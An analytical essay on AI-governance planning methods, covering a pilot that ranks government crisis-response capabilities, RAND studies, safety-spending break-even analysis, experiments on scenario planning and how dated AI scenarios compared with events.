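A government then chooses a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. In an invented example, it considers four scenarios: two national emergencies, a global catastrophe and a threat to human survival. Coordinating departments is moderately effective in all four, and its only drawbacks are the money and effort it takes. In the last three, the response would fail without it. Cutting off an AI system is no use in the national emergencies. In the other two, it is highly effective and the response would fail without it, but its side effects are significant in the catastrophe and severe in the threat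 to survival.

| Rule | When a capability counts | Coordination | Cutting off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It is at least moderately effective, without severe side effects | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Decisive only | It is highly effective, without severe side effects | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Do no harm | It is at least moderately effective and costs only money and effort | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Load-bearing | It is at least moderately effective, and the response would fail without it | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
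| Worst case | It passes the load-bearing rule in a threat to human survival | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The no-regret rule looks for capabilities that help without backfiring, and the worst-case rule treats a capability as insurance.

### What the pilot found

Most of the rules gave similar rankings. Institutional mobilisation (getting the responsible public bodies to act) and joint international action ranked at or near the top under almost all of them. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which institutional mobilisation passed in 4% of scenarios. Containing deployed AI systems passed it in 32%, the highest share for any capability. With 28 scenarios, those percentages would correspond to one scenario and nine scenarios.

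If this pattern holds, a government could start improving its coordination before ministers agree on how much risk to accept. But the rules overlap, so some of their results are likely to match. Any case that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule also passes the no-regret rule, and any case that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing rule. A rule that included cost would be a more independent check, because the ratings treat a £1 million coordination office and a £1 billion programme alike if neither harms anyone else.

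The ratings also suggest that governments would find it much harder to improvise in some crises than in others. The team put the gap between what a crisis would require and what a competent government could do unprepared at 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. This difference is plausible, even if the exact figures are not reliable, because health and cybersecurity agencies already exist.

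In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response would fail if any one of 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were missing. If that is right, ranking capabilities one at a time could mislead a government with a small budget. A government that could afford only six of the 12 would achieve nothing in such a scenario, while the same money might complete two responses to biological threats that needed three capabilities each. Even a government with all 12 would have only a 28% chance of success if each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others. However, asking only whether a response would fail, yes or no, probably exaggerates the problem, because an incomplete response can still reduce the damage.

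Four capabilities were useful only in scenarios that threatened human survival, not in global catastrophes. All four involved containing computing power, AI models, deployed systems or infrastructure. Such a short list is convenient for governments that want to insure against the worst threats, but only seven scenarios were in the most severe category, so adding or reclassifying one or two could change the list.

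The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. If the 13 were chosen at random, they would have only a one-in-five chance of including the capability that would rank first among all 65. Rating all 65 in 28 scenarios would require up to five judgements for each of 1,820 capability-scenario pairs. The team tried using language models as raters, but says that somebody must first check them against human experts. It treats its own rankings as tentative and presents them mainly as a demonstration.

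The team also compared its library of crises with the British government's five AI scenarios for 2030 and found that every crisis could occur in at least two of them. The government therefore cannot dismiss the crises as outside the futures it has considered, but a capability needed in two of those futures could still waste money in the other three. Most of the crises fit Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts, much better than Slow Burn, where progress slows.

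Two of the team's recommendations require few enough resources to be sensible whatever a fuller study finds. Governments should decide now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether that institution has working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Laws in the European Union and California already require companies to report serious AI incidents, but a report is useful only if the agency that receives it can act on it.

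### RAND's work on AI strategy

RAND's studies of AI strategy from 2025 and 2026 often recommend preparing for many futures, but few of them test a strategy in more than one. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) is the clearest exception. It used an economic model to test 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of futures, which differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another.

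The model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over people's work, from vertical automation, which improves processes machines already carry out. All the best-performing packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help.

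This is Robust Decision Making applied to AI, but its conclusion covers only the outcomes measured in the model. Sytsma judged the packages by growth in income and inequality, so a package that made dangerous accidents more likely would not score worse for it. The conclusion would also be hard to put into practice, because a subsidy for vertical automation could end up paying for horizontal automation too. This would happen if a company improved its customer-service software and then used it to replace its remaining staff. Sytsma recommends developing better ways to tell the two kinds of automation apart.

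*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses four scenarios without a full computer model. AI brings large benefits in all four, but the harm from accidents, misuse and unrest ranges from small to nearly catastrophic. For each scenario, Jackson considers how different countries and companies would fare with a strategy of resilience, which means limiting such harm and recovering from it. Resilience gives them a small advantage over competitors in the mildest scenario and may be necessary for their survival in the worst.

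Jackson also argues that resilience could let the loser of the race to build advanced AI overtake the winner. In an illustrative graph, a runner-up that gets the technology later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually pulls ahead. How long this takes depends partly on how large accident costs are relative to AI's benefits. As a made-up example, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the winner 90 and the runner-up 85.5. The winner gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5, so a runner-up that starts two years late catches up about six and a half years after the winner began. If accidents cost the winner only 50, and the runner-up still has 5% lower costs, it catches up 42 years after the winner began.

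The illustration leaves out harm to the runner-up before it has the technology, even though accidents spread across borders in the two worst scenarios. If the winner's accidents harmed the runner-up by 30 a year while it waited, catching up in the first case would take almost 20 years. Resilience measures also use resources, and if they used 4.5 a year, they would cancel out the entire advantage.

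The case for specific measures is stronger than the case for winning the race this way. Jackson suggests limiting how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, keeping a way to run power grids manually, and making it possible to switch off one customer's system in a data centre without switching off everyone else's. Measures like these should help with many kinds of accident, including some that nobody has described.

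Other RAND studies recommend robust strategies without testing them in this way. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) reviews existing strategy documents, sets out six archetypal strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps. It presents these steps as a foundation for a national strategy rather than as the result of testing across many futures. A step that fits all six strategies could still fail in a future that none of them allows for.

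Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and keeping its later options open. Sarma and colleagues also want American agencies to include AI scenarios in their contingency planning, including some in which AGI arrives soon. RAND's *Day After* exercises are tests, but only of how participants respond to a single crisis. Predd and colleagues report on six runs of one exercise, in which participants advised an imaginary president.

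The phrase "no-regret" has also become popular outside RAND. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting about "no-regrets" steps the US government could take against AI risks. In July, 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations studied two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking in both, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

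Taken literally, a "no-regret" action is at least as good as every alternative in every future, and hardly any action meets that standard. A £10 million testing unit causes £10 million of regret in a future where nobody needs it. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, a capability can pass the no-regret rule despite significant side effects, as long as they are not severe. "Low-regret" would usually be more accurate, preferably with a figure for the amount of regret.

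### How much safety spending would have to achieve

Break-even analysis calculates how much a measure must achieve to be worth its cost, so it doesn't require an agreed probability of disaster. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) provides the figures for a simple version. US government decisions about safety imply that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person.

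Suppose a country spends 1% of its output on reducing AI risk every year for 20 years. Ignoring interest and growth, the total is 20% of one year's output. The spending breaks even if it reduces everyone's risk of death by about 0.2 percentage points, which is a fifth of the risk if AI poses a 1% risk of death and a fiftieth if it poses a 10% risk.

Jones also examined many combinations of assumptions in a fuller model. In most of them, spending at least 1% of output a year was worthwhile, even without counting benefits to future generations. This tests the decision under varied assumptions, but the share of combinations in which spending is worthwhile is not the probability that it is worthwhile. The analysis is weakest on how much the money would reduce the risk. Two people who agree that AI poses a 10% risk can still disagree about the spending if one thinks nobody knows how to reduce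 that risk.

### Computer models of AI governance

Advocates of exploratory modelling have proposed a shared, open-source model of AI governance. It would generate tens of thousands of futures, and think tanks would adapt it to find out in which of them their own policies fail. One future might combine a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the destruction of the island's chip factories, an American stockpile of chips and a Dutch government unwilling to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. The software for running such experiments already exists, so the proposal's success depends more on whether think tanks have time to use the model than on whether it can be built. Think tanks that share a model might also all overlook whatever it omits, whereas their different approaches now give some protection against shared mistakes.

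Some working models exist, although supporters of such modelling have described it as almost absent from AI governance. For example, Sytsma's *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023), a master's thesis at TU Delft, simulates how competition for autonomous military technology could lead to an arms race.

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) models how scientists, the public and funding agencies respond to one another as AI spreads. The researchers ran the model with 5,000 combinations of 35 inputs and two starting conditions, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, and looked for patterns in budgets, resistance and public trust. This is exploratory modelling, but it was done to learn how the model behaves rather than to choose between government strategies. The sample is also sparse, since giving each of the 37 quantities just two values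 would produce about 137 billion combinations.

Another simulation, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), covers the organisations that build, test and buy AI. Its main example is about how much of a test to keep hidden from developers. In a smaller example, a testing organisation charges for submissions and lets a company enter many versions of a model but publish only the best result. If each of ten equally good versions has a 10% chance of reaching a high score by luck, the chance that at least one does is 65%, so buyers would often overestimate the model. The researchers say the simulation is meant to show which actors matter and how an effect spreads, not how large it will be. They also describe further uses they have not yet worked through.

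*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends using such simulations to test regulations before introducing them. That seems achievable for a single rule, such as one on whether to hide test questions. A model of a government's whole AI strategy would need many more assumptions about how people behave, with much less evidence for them.

### Planning with weak models and reactive rivals

Dutch flood planners do not know how fast the sea will rise, but they understand fairly well how a given rise would affect a barrier. AI planners have no comparable way to calculate how many dangerous systems a licensing scheme would stop. Mengesha and colleagues used their own judgement instead of a model, and they acknowledge that their scores for actions no government has ever taken are informed guesses.

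Besides comparing rival models, planners can write out a plan as a story. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that a dependable agreement needed verification technology that mostly did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it. Writing the story revealed the missing step without any equations, but it could not show how often the revised plan would fail.

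Flood planners also have an advantage in that the sea does not respond to their plans. AI companies and rival governments do. Suppose a country can slow its AI development or keep pace with a rival, with these invented scores:

| Choice | Rival slows | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 80 | 30 |
| Keep pace | 60 | 50 |

If the rival has a 30% chance of slowing down whatever the country does, the country's expected score is 45 for slowing down and 53 for keeping pace. But if slowing down and offering inspections raises the rival's chance of slowing to 60%, the expected score for slowing down is 60. If the rival instead sees an opportunity to get ahead, and its chance of slowing falls to 10%, the score is 35.

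In an XLRM table, the way a rival responds to each strategy belongs among the relations, even though the rival's decision is outside the planner's control. An analyst who lists the rival's behaviour among the outside uncertainties and samples it separately from the strategy would miss both effects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study such responses. In the final version of its model, dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, can give rivals a reason to cooperate. Planners could run several games like this as alternative models, because nobody knows which one governments are playing.

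Publishing a plan can help an adversary find its gaps. Mengesha and colleagues judged this risk acceptable because their scenarios came from published sources and a capable adversary could find the gaps anyway.

### When people disagree about what counts as success

The pilot's power-concentration class includes a crisis called "Winning the AGI Race". The American government's AI Action Plan, as Jackson describes it, treats winning the AI race as the source of national advantage. The plan's goal is therefore a crisis in the pilot, and more computer runs will not settle which view is right. The team found that none of the capabilities it rated was indispensable in that scenario, and suggests that either its list has a gap or an emergency response is the wrong remedy.

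The ratings also assume a well-meaning government. That is reasonable for a cyberattack, but in a power-concentration crisis the government itself may be seizing power. The ability to shut down any AI system in the country, which raters might have scored as highly effective, would then help the government do so. Planners could rate such capabilities twice, once for a trustworthy government and once for an untrustworthy one, and favour those with safeguards such as requiring a court's approval.

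*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two goals that opposing sides might share: people should keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and competing powers should remain stable enough to make this possible. These goals may be easy to accept because they are broad, and people who accept both could still disagree about whether to slow development. Lempert recommends that analysts, decision-makers and the public work out solutions together, using several models. This can at least show participants whether they disagree about facts or about what they want.

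### Measures that help in one future and harm in another

Many AI policies have opposite effects in different futures. According to *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Kritik Bakış, a US strategy focused on building the most advanced systems assumes that rivals will struggle to copy breakthroughs, while one focused on spreading American AI abroad often assumes that copying will be easy. Either strategy could waste resources and cost the US its lead if its assumption is wrong.

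Open-weight models present a similar choice. The Centre for Future Generations points out that they support innovation and help prevent a few companies from concentrating power, but need strong defences against misuse. Suppose a team used 32 scenarios like the pilot's, and releasing a powerful model's weights would help in the eight about power concentration, do harm in the 16 about biology and cyberattacks, and make no difference in the eight about loss of control. The release would do harm in twice as many scenarios as it would help in. If another team added eight scenarios about monopoly prices and eight about dependence on foreign suppliers, the release might help in 24 and do harm in 16.

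The mix of scenarios would have decided the answer, as with the American planning scenarios that were mostly about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but their pilot largely avoids it by rating only what governments do once a crisis develops. Governments and companies have to decide earlier whether to slow development or release a model's weights publicly, when they do not know which crisis is coming.

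Planners can sometimes change the measure to reduce the harm it does in the bad futures. A developer could first give a model to hospitals, software companies and security researchers under supervision, and release the weights only after these users had repaired the weaknesses it found. The delay would do some harm in futures where a few companies were gaining too much power, but the developer could still release the weights later, whereas it could never recall weights it had already released.

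## What experiments and past cases show about these methods

Governments should know whether scenarios and robust planning lead to better decisions before relying on them for choices as hard to undo as releasing a model's weights. An exercise can change people's beliefs but not their choices, and even different choices may not improve the result. Most experiments measure beliefs or choices because results can take decades to appear, and even these experiments are rare. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that there are at least 23 ways of building scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them, partly because many scholars doubt a laboratory can reproduce the complexity of a real organisation.

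### Effects on confidence

Planners often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) describes experiments in which MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they were less sure of their forecasts and gave wider ranges. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios offset overconfidence with another bias, the conjunction fallacy, in which people tend to find a detailed story more likely than the separate events in it. This could make them take extreme outcomes more seriously.

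*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with the opposite result to Schoemaker's. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group that read none. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their topics, so either difference might explain the conflict.

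Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students, in workshops that American transport agencies were holding to plan real investments. At an ocean port, experts said whether the agency should make each of 15 investments and how sure they were. They did this before the workshop and again after discussing several scenarios. They changed 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%.

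Derbyshire and colleagues count the port study as a failure to reproduce Schoemaker's finding, and say that their own experiment also failed to reproduce it. The port study is weak evidence against Schoemaker, because it measured confidence in a yes-or-no recommendation, while he measured the width of a range around a forecast. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledged in a later reply that Schoemaker had not directly tested the explanation based on the conjunction fallacy.

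Lower confidence helps only when people are overconfident. If the true value falls inside a manager's "90%" ranges only 60% of the time, wider ranges would be an improvement, but if it already falls inside them 90% of the time, widening them would just make them less informative.

### Stories that inflate probabilities

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that detailed scenarios can inflate people's probability estimates until they add up to more than 100%. For example, someone who reads a vivid account of each of the AI office's four futures might give them probabilities of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, which total 130%.

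Dividing each figure by 1.3 would bring the total back to 100%, but it would not correct for one story being more vivid than the others. If the director thinks the fast and unsafe future has a 25% chance, a gripping account of it might raise this to 35%. With the scores used earlier, strategy C has a higher expected score than A once the probability passes about 32%, so the director would switch from A to C without having learned anything new about AI. Planners who need probabilities should therefore ask for them before anyone reads the stories, and make sure they add up to 100%.

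The wording of the instructions also matters. Many planners ask for "plausible" extremes, hoping people will think more broadly than if asked what is probable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this in a controlled experiment about further waves of COVID-19 and the British housing market. Participants gave high and low values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. Those asked for extreme but "plausible" values gave much the same answers as those asked for "probable" ones, while those asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme answers.

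This is relevant to the British government's AI scenarios, because GO-Science defined each factor in its 2023 set by two "plausible but extreme" outcomes. Changing a word would take almost no effort. However, the experiment measured how extreme the answers were but did not test whether they were right, so asking for surprises could also produce ranges too wide to be useful.

### Effects on choices

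At the port, each expert first worked through a single scenario, assigned at random within their type of organisation. When experts changed their view of an investment, they usually moved in the direction that suited the scenario. If the group had judged the investment useful in that scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. If the group had judged it wasteful, 69% were against it, compared with 53% overall. The same experts supplied the group's judgements, so some agreement was likely anyway. Still, an official who shows ministers only one scenario may be influencing their decisions, even without claiming that it will happen.

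Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for all experts. They may have discounted a scenario that contradicted them, but part of the difference also comes from the scale, since someone who is already certain cannot become more certain.

Phadnis and colleagues also asked 27 experts at a federal agency how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. For each type, the options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside.

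| Recommended option | Before the workshop | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1: specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4: money set aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many experts would have changed their answers after a day of ordinary discussion. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible options, so some participants may have guessed what the organisers hoped to see. The statistical test treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although 27 people made 13 each. The shift towards flexibility is believable but less certain than the test result implies.

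In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to manage a hypothetical fishery, balancing income against the environment. Before choosing a policy, participants explored the options with a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. They were randomly assigned to one version of the tool, according to a talk by Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, the researchers had identified 18 with relatively high expected value, and had designed five of those to do well across a wide range of futures.

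The scenario and forecast groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding policies with high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Only the forecast group was given probabilities, which did not appear to help.

The experiment is good evidence that presenting scenarios can change a choice, since random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. The scenarios would have helped a manager who needed to avoid a collapse in fish stocks, but a manager who wanted the highest expected value would have done equally well with either version.

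Meissner and Wulf (2013) measured bias more directly in an experiment with 252 graduate management students, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. For instance, people may reject a plan that "loses 400 of 600 jobs" but accept the same plan when it "saves 200". Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions. People who have spent hours on an elaborate exercise may think their decision is better even if it isn't.

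*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a business simulation with a winning strategy. To win, players had to abandon a strategy that had worked in earlier rounds. Those who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had been very successful before, which is unfortunate because successful organisations may most need a push. The game also had a known answer, which a government planning for AI does not have.

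### Effects on results

Outside the laboratory, some scenario exercises have changed decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits a scenario about a deregulated, global market with leading the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops. *The impact of futures skills on decision making*, a case study of a dairy company, found that the company's futures projects did not directly change its decisions, although participants became better at anticipating change and more flexible in their thinking. Phadnis (2025), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, says that many organisations fail to apply what they learn from scenarios to their strategy.

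A bad exercise can do harm. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one. It argues that if scenarios show a strategy failing and nobody finds an acceptable alternative, managers may relieve the stress by playing down the threat and cling more tightly to the strategy. If this is right, the AI office should leave time in a workshop to work on a repair after showing that A fails in the fast and unsafe future.

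Phadnis and colleagues mention a study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful companies may have more money to spend on planning. A randomised trial would avoid this problem but would have to be very large. If, for example, scenario planning reduced the share of major plans that fail badly from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 300 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They might also have to wait decades to find out which plans had failed.

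Individual plans are hard to follow up for the same reason. After RAND's analysis, southern California's water agency added recycling and storage to its plan and agreed to review it regularly. Lempert and colleagues say that many other water agencies have since started using RDM. The model behind the California plan runs to 2030, so it is too early for a final verdict. In the Netherlands, the decision to keep the IJsselmeer's average winter level unchanged applies until at least 2050.

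Even in 2030, the Californian agency's bills will not be enough to judge whether its new plan was a better choice than the old one. If rain and snow have not declined much, the old plan would probably have coped too, and the extra spending will look unnecessary, as fire insurance does after a year without a fire. Analysts could compare the plans more fairly by putting the actual rainfall, water prices and demand into the model and calculating what each would have cost. But if the climate did not become drier, analysts still could not tell from this whether the agency was right to prepare for that possibility.

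The terrorism insurance case has a similar problem. Congress renewed the law, and Lempert and colleagues say that RAND's analysis contributed significantly to the debate. No attack in the United States since then has come close to the $40 billion in losses that mattered in that analysis, so the outcome doesn't show whether renewing the law was right. Both cases show that RDM can influence a real decision, but not how often it does, because the people who developed the method selected them.

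### Dated AI scenarios and what happened

AI scenarios can be compared with events sooner, because many include dates only a year or two ahead. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) gives year-by-year accounts of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, and the first part of one of them, "Plateau", can now be checked.

| In "Plateau" | Date in the scenario | What happened |
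|---|---|---|
| Software teams use coding agents routinely | Mid-2026 | Right: GO-Science reported in June 2026 that AI had already transformed software development |
| Models invent facts and get basic physics wrong | Early 2026 | Partly right: AI still had persistent weaknesses, but it beat PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions |
| General-purpose agents struggle with long tasks | Early 2026 | Wrong for software: AI could handle far longer tasks than two years earlier |
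| Money for huge data centres becomes harder to find | Early 2026 | Wrong at least until the end of 2025: the largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending since 2023 |
| AI progress levels off further | Late 2026 | Wrong: AI proved major mathematical conjectures that year |

The proofs contradict the idea in the "Plateau" scenario that progress had levelled off. What the scenario says about basic reasoning may still be partly true, because an AI system can prove a famous conjecture and still make silly mistakes. Progress could still stall in 2027, but at a much higher level than the scenario describes.

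"Big AI" fits better in some ways, since its agents carry out complex, multi-step work but still need people to oversee them. However, it also has China lagging because of a chip shortage, whereas GO-Science says that China now leads in open-weight systems and that America's lead is now contested. Neither scenario describes 2026 as a whole well.

The failure of "Plateau" does not show that the set of scenarios was bad. The five scenarios assume different rates of AI progress, so some of them had to be wrong, and the Centre's team said they were not predicting a single outcome. A government that planned only for "Plateau" would have been badly prepared, but it would have been misusing the set. Testing its policies against all five scenarios would have led it to consider rapid progress as well.

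*AI 2027* is harder to judge because many of its most important events are still in the future, but its writers' forecasts are easier to assess. The speed-up in AI progress that they estimated in November 2026 counts against their earlier model, which they had used to give such a speed-up a very low probability.

### What Britain changed after three years

Before replacing its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science reviewed the five original factors and decided they still captured the main uncertainties. Most changes to the factors came from peer reviewers, who wanted clearer distinctions.

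| 2023 factor | 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Capability | Capability, now including limits on computing power, data and algorithms |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access |
| Safety | Security |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption, with job losses as a separate factor |
| Geopolitics | Global cooperation |

The evidence behind the factors had gone out of date much faster, and GO-Science rewrote all of it. Since 2023, chatbots had become agents that could plan and carry out long tasks. ChatGPT had grown from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. A Chinese company, DeepSeek, had trained a system for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth. The new scenarios describe what people will still do better than AI in 2030, rather than the features of particular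 models, so that they stay current for longer.

This suggests that planners can keep a good list of factors for several years but need to check the values and evidence much more often. A department that tested a policy against the 2023 set should test it again, even though the factors look familiar.

GO-Science says that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials find the scenarios helpful, but not that their policies improved. Better evidence would be a list of policies that departments changed after testing them against the scenarios, with the reason for each change.

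### What would count against a method

Herman Kahn, who helped develop scenarios at RAND, said in 1979 that some scenarios reflect the real world and others do not. The Honest Broker's *Hits and Misses* (2025) quotes this to explain why energy scenarios are not forecasts. On Kahn's view, a scenario cannot be faulted just because it did not come true. But if planners answered every criticism this way, no evidence could count for or against their methods.

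Planners can test some claims in a robust plan directly if they write down the conditions in which they expect the plan to fail. For example, RAND's analysis of the California water plan traced the plan's failures to three conditions occurring together. If costs had risen far above the estimate when none of the three had occurred, the analysis would have been wrong about the plan's weaknesses.

A set of scenarios can also fail because events fall outside all of them. One miss is weak evidence that an office's sets are too narrow. Suppose an office produces sets on ten unrelated topics and says beforehand that each has a 90% chance of covering what happens. If that estimate is right, there is a 65% chance that at least one set will miss, but only about a 1% chance that four or more will. Four misses would therefore be strong evidence that the sets are too narrow. Judging coverage only in retrospect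 is less reliable because of hindsight, as with the test of the Polyscene program on recent wars.

*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) presents a more formal approach from economics. It measures how well each scenario agrees with a reference forecasting model, and allows for the set of scenarios being incomplete. The method is useful for a central bank with a well-tested model of inflation. Under deep uncertainty it could be misleading, because a scenario might score badly for including a possibility that the model leaves out.

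The effect of scenarios on choices is the easiest to test, and finding no effect would be the strongest evidence against them. GO-Science could ask 40 policy teams to record their preferred option and their reasons, then give its scenarios to a random half and an ordinary evidence briefing to the rest. A month later, both groups would record their choices again, and reviewers who did not know which teams had seen the scenarios would judge whether the new plans dealt with more of the ways they could fail. The other 20 teams could then receive the scenarios.
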